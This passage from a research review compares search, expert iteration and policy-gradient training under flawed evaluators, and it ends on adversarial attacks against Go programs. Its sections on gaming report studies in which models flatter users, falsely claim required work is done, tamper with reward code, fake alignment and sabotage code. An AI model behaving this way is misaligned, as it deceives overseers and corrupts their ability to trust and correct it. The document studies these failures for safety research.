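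The gain cannot exceed the smaller limit, and Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes close to it. Their construction compares every pair in a fixed set of answers. Ranking m answers this way takes about m²/2 comparisons, so √M replaces M inside the logarithm.

For example, suppose one answer in a thousand suits a prompt. With 3,000 comparisons, the data limit is about 2.0σ. The KL limit reaches that level at 1.9 nats, which corresponds to best-of-18, so drawing more than 18 answers cannot raise the possible gain. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is 3.6σ, and the two limits meet at 6.4 nats, or about 1,600 draws. A hundred times as much data therefore supports about ninety times as many draws but raises the possible gain by only about 80%.

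This example is useful because it shows that the KL divergence an evaluator can support grows with the logarithm of its training data. A designer who increases the search faster than that risks overoptimization. The specific numbers should not guide a real system, because nobody knows p for a real reward model. A real reward model can also generalize to answers that resemble those it has seen, whereas the proof assumes that a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it.

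Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies of each size on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a curve in log M for 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker evidence for the square root. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) did better than log M in statistical tests. When about a third of the labels were wrong, the fits were somewhat looser, at 94.7% to 96.3%, and log M did marginally better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy.

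These fits test only the dependence on M, since each one uses the best value of n. Support for the dependence on K comes from the proof and the earlier finding that gold scores at first rise with the square root of KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues obtained nearly the same fits after replacing best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, in which they reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers by their proxy scores instead of training a policy. The similar fits therefore do not replicate the comparison with PPO.

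The law also leaves open whether true scores fall after the peak or only flatten, since an upper limit that levels off is compatible with either. In the construction that comes close to the limit, true scores flatten because the reward model gives each answer its average true score given the data, and so does not systematically overrate the answers it ranks highest. The proxies of Gao and colleagues did overrate their highest-ranked answers, and the gold score fell. The new fits use only the heights of the peaks, which cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

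### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Many systems use a checker that accepts or rejects an answer instead of a reward model that grades it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate checker, although unit tests for code can miss unusual cases and checkers for maths often recognize only some valid answers.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what happens with an imperfect one. Suppose the policy answers a problem correctly with probability p, and the checker accepts correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. The program draws N answers and submits a random one from those accepted. It succeeds with probability

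(τp/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = τp + f(1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts any one answer. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, and success levels off at τp/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. More draws raise the chance that at least one answer is accepted without making an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

The ceiling on success depends heavily on how hard the problem is. With a checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, success can reach 95% if the policy is right half the time, 51% if it is right 5% of the time, and only 9% if it is right 0.5% of the time. A long search is most likely to end with a wrong answer on the hardest problems, which are also where people are most tempted to use one.

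Under this rule, success levels off but does not fall when the checker has fixed error rates on a given problem. If the program submits the highest-scoring answer instead, Iyengar shows that success approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. That share can be lower than the share among good scores generally, in which case further search reduces success. A graded evaluator can therefore produce the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

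A language model can produce correct answers much more often than a selection method picks them. Given enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of a set of maths problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. Adding more judges may not close this gap, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers in one maths test fooled at least six of the eight language models used as judges.

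These errors matter more if the accepted answers become training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that draws N solutions to each maths problem and trains the model to prefer one that passes a checker to one that fails. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before a solution passed, and had human experts re-examine a sample of the passing solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models given the same job judged only 12.6% and 24.4% wrong in the last group, so an automated audit would have badly underestimated the error rate.

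Iyengar's formula predicts this pattern, which also supports the earlier concern that imitating rare successes gives extra weight to luck and to flaws in the checker. More search did not help the trained model either. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising N from 2 to 16 tripled the number of training pairs, but the average score on five maths tests fell from 21.7 ± 0.5 to 20.7 ± 0.3. The untrained model scored 17.9, so the loop still helped. The expert checks are stronger evidence than this decline, which is small and comes from a paper in which Rao and colleagues were arguing for their own method. That method has the model correct its failed attempts, and it scored 22.2 ± 0.5.

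### Ensembles and pessimism

If overoptimization comes from answers that one evaluator overrates, other evaluators might score those answers lower. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the proxies disagreed. The setup otherwise followed Gao and colleagues, with openly available models, a gold model of 7 billion parameters and n up to 12,500. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human annotators disagree about that often.

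With best-of-n, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Ensembles that used the lowest score or penalized disagreement showed no overoptimization. Plain averaging still overoptimized with noisy labels, because one badly mistaken proxy can pull up the average. The benefit for each answer was smaller than these percentages suggest. With noisy labels and mid-sized proxies, the ensembles' answers beat those of a single proxy only about 58% of the time.

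The same remedies were less effective with PPO, where they reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A KL penalty alone had to be twenty times as large to eliminate it, and that substantially reduced performance. The runs were not matched for proxy score or computation, so the difference may not mean that PPO optimizes harder against the evaluator. Coste and colleagues say they found overoptimization hard to observe with best-of-n unless the labels were noisy, because they could not draw enough samples.

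Best-of-n and PPO also failed in different ways. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, best-of-n with a single proxy named the right one but added an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. PPO produced a long paragraph that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. If the initial policy rarely repeats itself at such length, best-of-n has few such answers to choose from, but PPO can keep making them more common.

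Another remedy, pessimism, lowers the score of any answer the evaluator probably cannot judge well. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. A poor prediction means the answer is probably unusual, so the program subtracts a penalty in proportion to the error. They trained this network only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The study measured true quality by whether the answer was correct, so it used no second reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of n and at n = 512.

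| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 points at n = 512. Stopping at the best n without the penalty would have gained 7.8 of those points, though finding the best n requires problems with known answers. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with the penalty as rising steadily with n, but their figures show it dropping 1.5 points from its peak.

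On the two harder sets, the program did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard, which tests reasoning outside maths, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost never correct. Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer wasn't in the required format. A method that mainly rejects badly formatted answers would help on these tests but might miss an exploit that looked like an ordinary answer.

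Pessimism can also be too strong. Huang and colleagues (2025) keep the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original policy. According to Yu and colleagues, this prevents the decline at high n but seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n, because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones.

It isn't obvious how to extend either remedy to a full search-and-distillation loop. Five proxies trained on the same data will share some errors, as Iyengar's judges did, and a loop would give the search many rounds to find them. The penalty for unusual answers depends on what the policy typically writes. If a few exploits escaped the penalty and the network learned to imitate them, they would become typical. A penalty retrained on the new policy's answers could then stop penalizing them, while one never retrained might start to penalize real improvements. Neither study tested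 whether these problems occur.

### Human judgment and the policy's goals

A gold reward model makes these experiments affordable, but it makes errors. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 draws was an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored it higher than "A sponge", so it counted as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design captures only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

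They also suspect that reward models resemble one another too closely for the results to apply directly to human judgment. If the gold model and the proxies all overrate long answers, then selecting for length raises both scores, even when a person would consider the extra text padding. Overoptimization against real human judgment could therefore begin earlier than the curves suggest. Studies that evaluate answers using known solutions or human experts avoid this problem, but so far they cover mainly maths and reasoning problems.

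Best-of-n does not change the network, but PPO does, so a policy trained with PPO keeps its new behavior after the reward model is removed. None of these studies measured whether that behavior is a loose collection of stylistic tricks or something more like a goal, and this cannot be determined from the two methods having equal proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues also assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Their experiments only scored the trained policy's answers to ordinary prompts, so they don't show what it had learned to pursue. To find that out, an experimenter would have to test it in situations where a high proxy score and the intended task call for different behaviour, as in the maze with blue doors and red objects.

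## Experiments that train with expert iteration and with policy gradients

Few experiments train policies with both expert iteration and policy gradients, and those that do mainly compare the policies' performance. Researchers have usually used only one method when studying what a policy learns from a flawed signal, so the evidence on each method's risks comes from different models and tasks.

### Expert iteration and REINFORCE in Hex

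Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE on 9×9 Hex. Their REINFORCE runs followed the first AlphaGo's method of training by imitation and then by policy gradient. Both methods started from the best network from the earlier imitation experiments, and neither used a value network.

The experiments tested three versions of expert iteration. One ran for three rounds and collected 243,000 search decisions in each. The other two retrained the network more often, adding less data each time. One of these kept only the latest 243,000 decisions, and the other kept them all.

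Expert iteration learned stronger policies than REINFORCE for the same number of network evaluations, averaged over five training runs. The policy improved in every round, and the runs differed little. Retraining more often helped considerably, and keeping the old data seemed to help slightly.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the stability to how the two methods find good moves. A policy gradient reinforces whatever beat the current opponent, which may be a trick that works only against that opponent. The search checks several replies to a move before selecting it, so the network is less likely to learn such tricks.

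The comparison has some limits. Counting network evaluations leaves out the random games that the search plays to score positions, although the network was the slower part on the machine used in the experiment. REINFORCE is also a simpler policy gradient method than PPO. Since every simulated game ended with a real winner, neither method had a flawed evaluator to exploit.

### Cutting solids into blocks

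Narayanan and Persson (2026), in *HexIt*, studied how to divide a solid object into hexahedra (blocks with six four-sided faces), a problem unrelated to the game. Engineering simulations often need such divisions. A network adds vertices, edges and faces one at a time until every piece is a hexahedron and the shapes pass a geometric test. The network took a median of 153 decisions on the test solids it solved, and random moves never succeeded in 6,000 attempts at the main test set.

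The network first trained on 22,465 solids with known decompositions. In each round of expert iteration, the program ran the network repeatedly on training solids, mostly ones the network had not yet solved. The program saved the best decompositions that passed the test, and the network trained on them along with some of the original examples. The search was repeated sampling with a filter, closer to best-of-n than to the tree search used in Hex.

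In two independent runs of up to five rounds, the share of solids that the network solved within 20 attempts rose from 20.3% to 35.5% for large solids with bevelled edges and from 91.5% to 94.4% for small ones. For solids without bevels, that share was already near 99%, and the success rate of a single attempt fell by about 3 percentage points.

Narayanan and Persson tested whether longer training explained the gains by continuing one run without adding new solutions after the first round. Its validation score rose only from 0.533 to 0.540, while the normal run reached 0.574. The gains seem to come from the new solutions, although the difference between the two final scores was just short of statistical significance.

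A separate, smaller experiment compared ways of updating the network. Every method started from the same cloned network and trained for three rounds on 64 small solids, with 1,024 attempts per round. VinePPO is a version of PPO that evaluates intermediate states by playing several continuations from them. POPO trains only on successful attempts and limits how much the network changes. One version of POPO weighted the successes for each solid equally, and the other gave more weight to those to which the network already assigned high probability. The table gives the percentage of solids solved.

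| Method | Training solids, one attempt | Validation solids, one attempt | Validation solids, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned network, no update | 31.3 | 51.3 | 94.4 |
| POPO, equal weights | 31.1 | 47.4 | 94.3 |
| POPO, likely successes favoured | 38.8 | 50.0 | 90.6 |
| PPO with KL limit | 16.6 | 35.4 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with KL limit | 18.1 | 39.8 | 86.3 |
| VinePPO with KL limit | 10.0 | 27.1 | 79.8 |

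Without the KL limit, PPO and GRPO solved fewer than 1% of the training solids in a single attempt. The cloned network had won 339 of its 1,024 attempts in the first round. By the third round, PPO without the limit won 24 attempts and GRPO won 5.

These results are weaker evidence for expert iteration than they look, because the small experiment did not include the full method, which used 12,000 training solids and far more computation. POPO with equal weights is perhaps the nearest substitute, and it did not improve the network. The experiment shows that imitating successes did much less damage than the policy gradients, but not that expert iteration would have outperformed them with the same resources.

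The methods also used different training signals. Expert iteration and POPO used only whether each attempt passed, while the policy gradient methods received a reward after every move for reducing a measure of the remaining defects. Narayanan and Persson think this reward probably contributed to the failures, because the mesh has to become much less regular before it can be solved.

The updates may also have been too large. The KL limit was supposed to stop a round's training when the average divergence passed 0.05 nats. It stopped every round at step 20 of 1,000, the earliest it could, and by then the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.19. Nobody had tuned the settings for this experiment, and smaller updates might have worked better. Earlier attempts at PPO with a KL limit had left the network close to where it started.

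### Accuracy and coverage

Policy gradients can work well with a suitable reward. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. When the reward was the share of tests a program passed, the single-attempt success rate on one set of problems rose from 21.1% to 25.7%. When the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, it fell to 9.2%. A failed run may therefore be due more to the reward design than to the policy gradient.

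The successful run also reduced the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, from 54.1% to 51.6%, because the model's answers became less varied. In HexIt, POPO had a similar effect when it favoured successes to which the network already gave high probability. It raised the single-attempt success rate on the training solids but reduced the share of validation solids solved within 20 attempts. Full expert iteration raised success within 20 attempts on the bevelled solids, possibly because it kept adding solutions to problems the network had previously failed to solve.

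Training for the best of several answers can counteract this loss of variety, and a policy gradient can do it. Bagirov and colleagues replace each answer's reward with one based on the best score in random groups that include it. For example, suppose four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. An ordinary policy gradient that subtracts the average score of 0.425 makes the top two more likely. If the aim is the best of two answers, each answer's credit is the average of the higher score in the three pairs that contain it:

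- The answers scoring 0 and 0.2 each get 0.57.
- The answer scoring 0.5 gets 0.67.
- The answer scoring 1 gets 1.

The average credit is 0.70, so only the top answer becomes more likely. A policy gradient can thus include the kind of selection people associate with search, and an experiment that compares "selection" with "policy gradients" has to specify how each method selects answers.

### Expert iteration on tasks that reward gaming

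Expert iteration can teach a model to game its reward. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) trained gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on a series of tasks that Denison and colleagues had designed. On every task, the model can earn a high reward only by gaming. The tasks progress from flattering the user to falsely reporting that required work is complete. In the last task, which was used only for testing, the model can tamper with the code that computes its reward.

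For each task, the researchers sampled attempts, kept those that passed a reward threshold, fine-tuned the model on them and moved on to the next task. They stopped a run if a task produced fewer than ten successful attempts. In one version, every attempt was independent. In the other, the model could make up to five attempts in one context, seeing its reward and reflecting on it after each failure, and only the successful attempt went into the training data. Both versions had the same budget of output tokens, and the trained models had a single attempt at each test.

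With independent attempts, two of the three runs produced too few successes on the third task and stopped there. The other run completed the training tasks, and no model in this version tampered with its reward. With shared contexts, two of the three runs completed the training tasks. Models in two of the three runs tampered with their reward at test time, though very rarely.

The shared context let the model find behaviour that independent sampling would almost never produce. Before any training, gpt-4o-mini never gamed the fourth task in 10,240 single attempts, but it gamed the task in 2% of trials that allowed repeated attempts and reflection. Zero successes in 10,240 attempts make a true rate above about 0.03% unlikely. Even at that rate, the model would need about 70 independent attempts to have a 2% chance of gaming the task at least once.

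The limit on how much best-of-n can amplify a rare answer does not apply here, because feedback changes the distribution that the next attempt is sampled from. The amplification step can therefore find an exploit that the policy almost never produces on its own, and distillation can teach the policy to produce it without feedback.

The experiment was small, with one model, three runs per version and default training settings. The number of training examples also differed between versions. On the first task, independent attempts produced 282 to 336 examples per run, while shared contexts produced 71 to 91. Because two runs with independent attempts stopped early, the results for later tasks come from very few trained models.

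The tasks also exaggerate the problem, since every accepted example involved gaming. In ordinary training, many high-scoring answers would be honest. The results still show that filtering and imitation can spread gaming to new tasks, even without a policy gradient.

### When the filtered data contain no reward hacks

Removing bad answers before distillation does not always prevent reward hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) generated answers using a system prompt that encouraged the model to hack its reward, then discarded every answer that contained a hack. They trained the model on the remaining answers without the system prompt, and it hacked more often than before.

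Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning in the accepted answers. A model that has been told to hack may consider doing so at length and then solve the problem honestly. The final answer passes the filter, but training also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, and similar reasoning may later end in a hack.

In search and distillation, outcome labels do not fully describe what the network will learn. A network trained only on final answers would avoid this route, but language models often train on their reasoning as well. The risk seems greatest when amplification gives the model extra context that distillation then removes. McKee-Reid and colleagues' shared contexts and the cues in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' self-distillation loop are examples of such context.

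When a policy gradient rewards a whole answer for its correct result, it also reinforces the reasoning, including any thoughts about cheating. Distillation has the same problem, but it lets programmers check or rewrite the reasoning before training, which helps only if they know what to look for.

### Reward hacking under direct outcome reinforcement

The evidence that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour is stronger for direct outcome reinforcement. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking methods, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments Anthropic had used to train its own models.

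The model learned to hack. It also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned and tried to sabotage code when working as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

The researchers prevented most of this spread by presenting reward hacking as acceptable in the training prompt. The model still learned to hack but did not become more broadly misaligned. This suggests that how a model generalizes from being rewarded for a hack matters, as well as how strongly training selects for high rewards.

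This finding complements that of Azarbal and colleagues. Training on honest answers written under an instruction to hack made hacking more common once the instruction was removed, while training on hacks that the prompt allowed had less effect on behaviour elsewhere. In both cases, the relation between the prompt and the behaviour affected how the training generalized. Neither result obviously depends on whether a policy gradient or an imitation step updates the weights.

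We cannot conclude that direct outcome reinforcement is worse than expert iteration just because its reported failures were more severe. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a different model and far more elaborate training and tests than McKee-Reid and colleagues did. MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave their model knowledge of the hacks in advance, which made the hacks easier to discover. Expert iteration might have spread similar misbehaviour if the model had started with the same knowledge and found the same hacks.

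### Collapse in on-policy distillation

Some methods called distillation are policy gradient methods. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model scores each token (a word or part of a word) by the probability the teacher gives it. The student trains only on text it wrote itself. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that this method amounts to reinforcement learning with the teacher as a reward model.

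In the version they study, the update for each token has the weight

A = log p_teacher − log p_student

where both probabilities are for the token that the student wrote, given everything before it. If the student gave the token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, A is +1.39 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 1%, A is −2.30 and the token becomes less likely.

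Cui and colleagues compared a successful run with a failed one by testing both on competition mathematics. In the successful run, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition. The failed run used a different teacher, Qwen3-4B, to train a smaller model from the same family. Accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%, while 99.4% of answers reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

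Both runs converged smoothly, so the training curves showed little sign of the problem, but it was visible in the teacher's scores before training began. When Cui and colleagues ranked the original student's answers by those scores, the highest-ranked answers in the failed setting were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. In the successful setting, the highest-ranked answers were shorter and more often correct.

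A likely reason is that repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose a student has repeated a sentence several times and gives the next word a probability of 99%, while the teacher gives it 98%. The weight is then only −0.01. The teacher might give a useful new step in an argument a lower probability, and the step could then receive a much lower weight. A model that writes well can therefore still be bad at evaluating text that it would never have written.

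Two remedies reduced the collapse with the same teacher. Ignoring answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy over four maths tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about 10% of the sampled answers were then used for training. Starting with a student that had already learned from good examples raised it to 16.4%, partly because that student was better to begin with. With two larger teachers, ignoring the overlong answers raised average accuracy by 0.5 and 2.6 points.

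This filter worked because the bad answers were easy to recognize by their length. Azarbal and colleagues' filter removed every hack and still failed, because the answers it accepted still had the harmful pattern in their reasoning. How much a filter helps depends on whether it removes the features that training would otherwise reinforce.

The successful runs also made existing abilities more reliable without visibly adding new ones. After extra sampling and manual checks, Cui and colleagues found no competition problem that a trained student could solve but the original student could not. They studied only small models on mathematics. More samples might also have revealed new abilities in the trained students or more solutions from the original one.

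Their collapse is a reason to be careful with the word "distillation", but it is not direct evidence against expert iteration, because no search selected what this student learned. The two methods become more similar when a search uses a learned evaluator to select among the student's own answers. The same preference for repetitive text could then enter the distillation data.

### The missing head-to-head test

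No published experiment seems to train the same model with both expert iteration and policy gradients on the same flawed evaluator, match how strongly the two methods select, and then test whether the resulting misbehaviour spreads. Sessa and colleagues came close with their best-of-8 comparison, but they measured scores and not how the policies behaved in other settings. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO but did not distil the best-of-n answers.

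*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design to repair models that already exploit a reward model. It reconstructs the reward that a model seems to follow and separates out the parts associated with hacking. Three of its repairs then use PPO, while a fourth trains the model on its own answers that score well for legitimate reasons. The paper reports that the repairs reduce hacking and keep capabilities within 3% of the original model's. Unlike the missing experiment, it does not test which training method causes more hacking.

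A suitable experiment could start with programming problems and a checker that has a known flaw, such as accepting a particular kind of wrong program. A stricter checker, which never influences training, would record whether programs really worked. Copies of one language model would then train in different ways:

- Expert iteration would draw several answers per problem, copy the one with the highest score from the flawed checker and repeat.
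- A policy gradient would use the same problems and scores, with separately tuned settings.
- Another policy gradient would aim at the same best-of-n distribution that expert iteration copies. Comparing it with expert iteration would isolate the effect of imitation from that of the target.
- A version of the ordinary policy gradient that ignores failed answers would show how much negative feedback matters.

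The researchers should compare the models at equal scores from the flawed checker, not at equal KL divergence. They should repeat the comparison at equal true ability and at equal computation. They should also compare the methods over many rounds, because the first update can be the same for both.

The most informative tests would be run after training, without the flawed checker. They would include new tasks where getting a high score and achieving the intended result require different actions, and tests for deception or sabotage like those of MacDiarmid and colleagues. Researchers should also vary whether the search adds instructions or feedback that training later removes, since this could matter more than the method of updating the weights.

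Measuring rare behaviour requires a large experiment. Distinguishing a 1% rate of misbehaviour from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 test attempts per model, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would also need many separate training runs, because a chance discovery early in one run could determine what the model learns afterwards.

If the models misbehaved equally at the same evaluator score, the strength of selection would probably matter more than the training method. If expert iteration still produced less misbehaviour, imitation itself would offer some protection. Comparing expert iteration with a policy gradient aimed at the same best-of-n distribution would help show whether that protection came from copying answers or from the distribution itself.

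## The record of game engines and reasoning systems built on search

Programs that search have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and people have had years to study how they fail. Nobody built these programs to compare training methods, so they cannot replace the missing experiment. But they show how much of a system's ability comes from search and which errors remain after it.

### Deep Blue

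Three of the engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue describe it in "Deep Blue" (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002). The 1997 version had 480 purpose-built chess chips and examined 100 to 200 million positions per second, or roughly 18 to 36 billion in a three-minute turn. It scored positions on about 8,000 features, such as king safety. The engineers set most of the weights by hand and used automated analysis for a few. They also gave the program an opening book prepared with grandmasters, a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games and tables of solved endgames.

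Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. The team then redesigned the chips and added features, partly to correct weaknesses the match had exposed. The new version beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997.

Deep Blue played at world-champion level without distillation or a policy trained on outcomes. A lost game changed its play only if an engineer worked out what had gone wrong and changed a feature or a weight. Its objective was a formula that its engineers could read, so they didn't have to wonder whether training had given it a different objective.

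These advantages depended on chess, where experts could list most of what makes a position good and a move that the formula overrated could lose at most a game. Choosing among billions of positions selects very strongly for whatever the formula rewards. With a hand-written formula for running a business, the same amount of search would probably find plans that scored well but ruined the company.

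### Strength with and without search

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero combine a network with a search, and researchers have measured each part. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a Go tournament on its own, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test in chess with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open program of the same type. The table gives Elo ratings, which are on separate scales for Go and chess.

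| Program | Policy output alone | Value output alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 5 seconds per move) | 3,055 | not tested | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess, 400 simulations) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess, 400 simulations) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the strength of AlphaGo Zero's network. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network alone was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search on 176 graphics processors. Repeated distillation had taken the network from random play to roughly professional strength.

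The chess gaps between play with search and play from the policy output alone are smaller, at 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. These figures may understate what a network can do without search. The policy output learns how the search divides its visits, which helps guide the search but is not quite the same as learning which move is best. Ruoss and colleagues also point out that engine designers adjust value networks for speed, because the search calls them many times.

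Ruoss and colleagues tested how far distillation could go by training a network of 270 million parameters on 15.3 billion move scores from Stockfish 16, with the aim of predicting those scores. The network reached 2,299 points in the same tournament and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, while the version of Stockfish it learned from reached 2,711 and solved 99.8%. The network played at grandmaster level against people on the website Lichess.

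The training labels left out some of what Stockfish's search had found. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the checkmate would take. The labels therefore did not train the network to choose a checkmate in two moves over one in ten.

If run-time search is the main danger, as Millidge's argument suggests, designers could distill the search into a network and then run the network without it. The resulting player would still be strong, but weaker by several hundred Elo points in chess and about 2,000 in Go.

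A good network also reduces the amount of search needed. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second while Stockfish examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Deep Blue examined over a thousand times as many positions per second as AlphaZero. By that measure, Deep Blue was under far more optimization pressure, but its objective was easier to inspect and correct than AlphaZero's.

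### Contradictions between the policy and value outputs

AlphaZero's policy output, which suggests moves, and its value output, which predicts the result, can disagree about the same position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) found this in many positions and called it "policy-value misalignment", a term that refers to the disagreement between the outputs and not to the program's goals. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis that covers the same finding, gives an example in which the policy output picks a winning move while the value output predicts a loss.

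The separate training targets help explain this. If a player finds the right move in a winning position but loses after a later blunder, training pushes the policy output toward the right move and the value output toward predicting a loss.

AlphaZero played optimally with search in the thesis's tests, but it played much worse when it replayed the same games by sampling moves directly from its policy output. The thesis concludes that the policy is just good enough that averaging many simulations produces strong play. A modified training method cut the contradictions by more than half, but both versions played optimally with search, so ordinary games could not have revealed the difference.

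In this case the search compensated for the network's errors without removing them. Someone who tests only the full program could miss those errors, and they would matter if a developer later reduced the search or used the network in unfamiliar positions.

### Attacks on KataGo

An opponent can deliberately look for unfamiliar positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which is trained much like AlphaZero. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

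Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by inducing it to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. When KataGo ran eight simulations, or visits, per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although a version that used more computation to model KataGo's search exactly still won 88%. A hard-coded rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely.

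Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture. The adversary generally played Go poorly, and human amateurs could beat it.

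| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching about 2,400 times as much reduced the adversary's win rate by 25 percentage points and took over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The win rate with the larger search comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

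More search therefore reduced the errors but did not remove them. The difference between the two attacks fits the earlier account of when search can correct an evaluator. After a premature pass, the opponent can end the game immediately, so even a shallow search can reach the real result. The ring's capture may be dozens of moves away, and the network rates the ring as safe in most positions before then, so the search rarely explores the lines where the ring dies. Unlimited search would eventually find them, but ten million visits per move often did not.

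One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

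### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer network that used only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, although the 17.5% figure comes from only 40 games.

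Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defenses. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which analyzes the board by combining small local patterns. Every defended program lost to newly trained adversaries.

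| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
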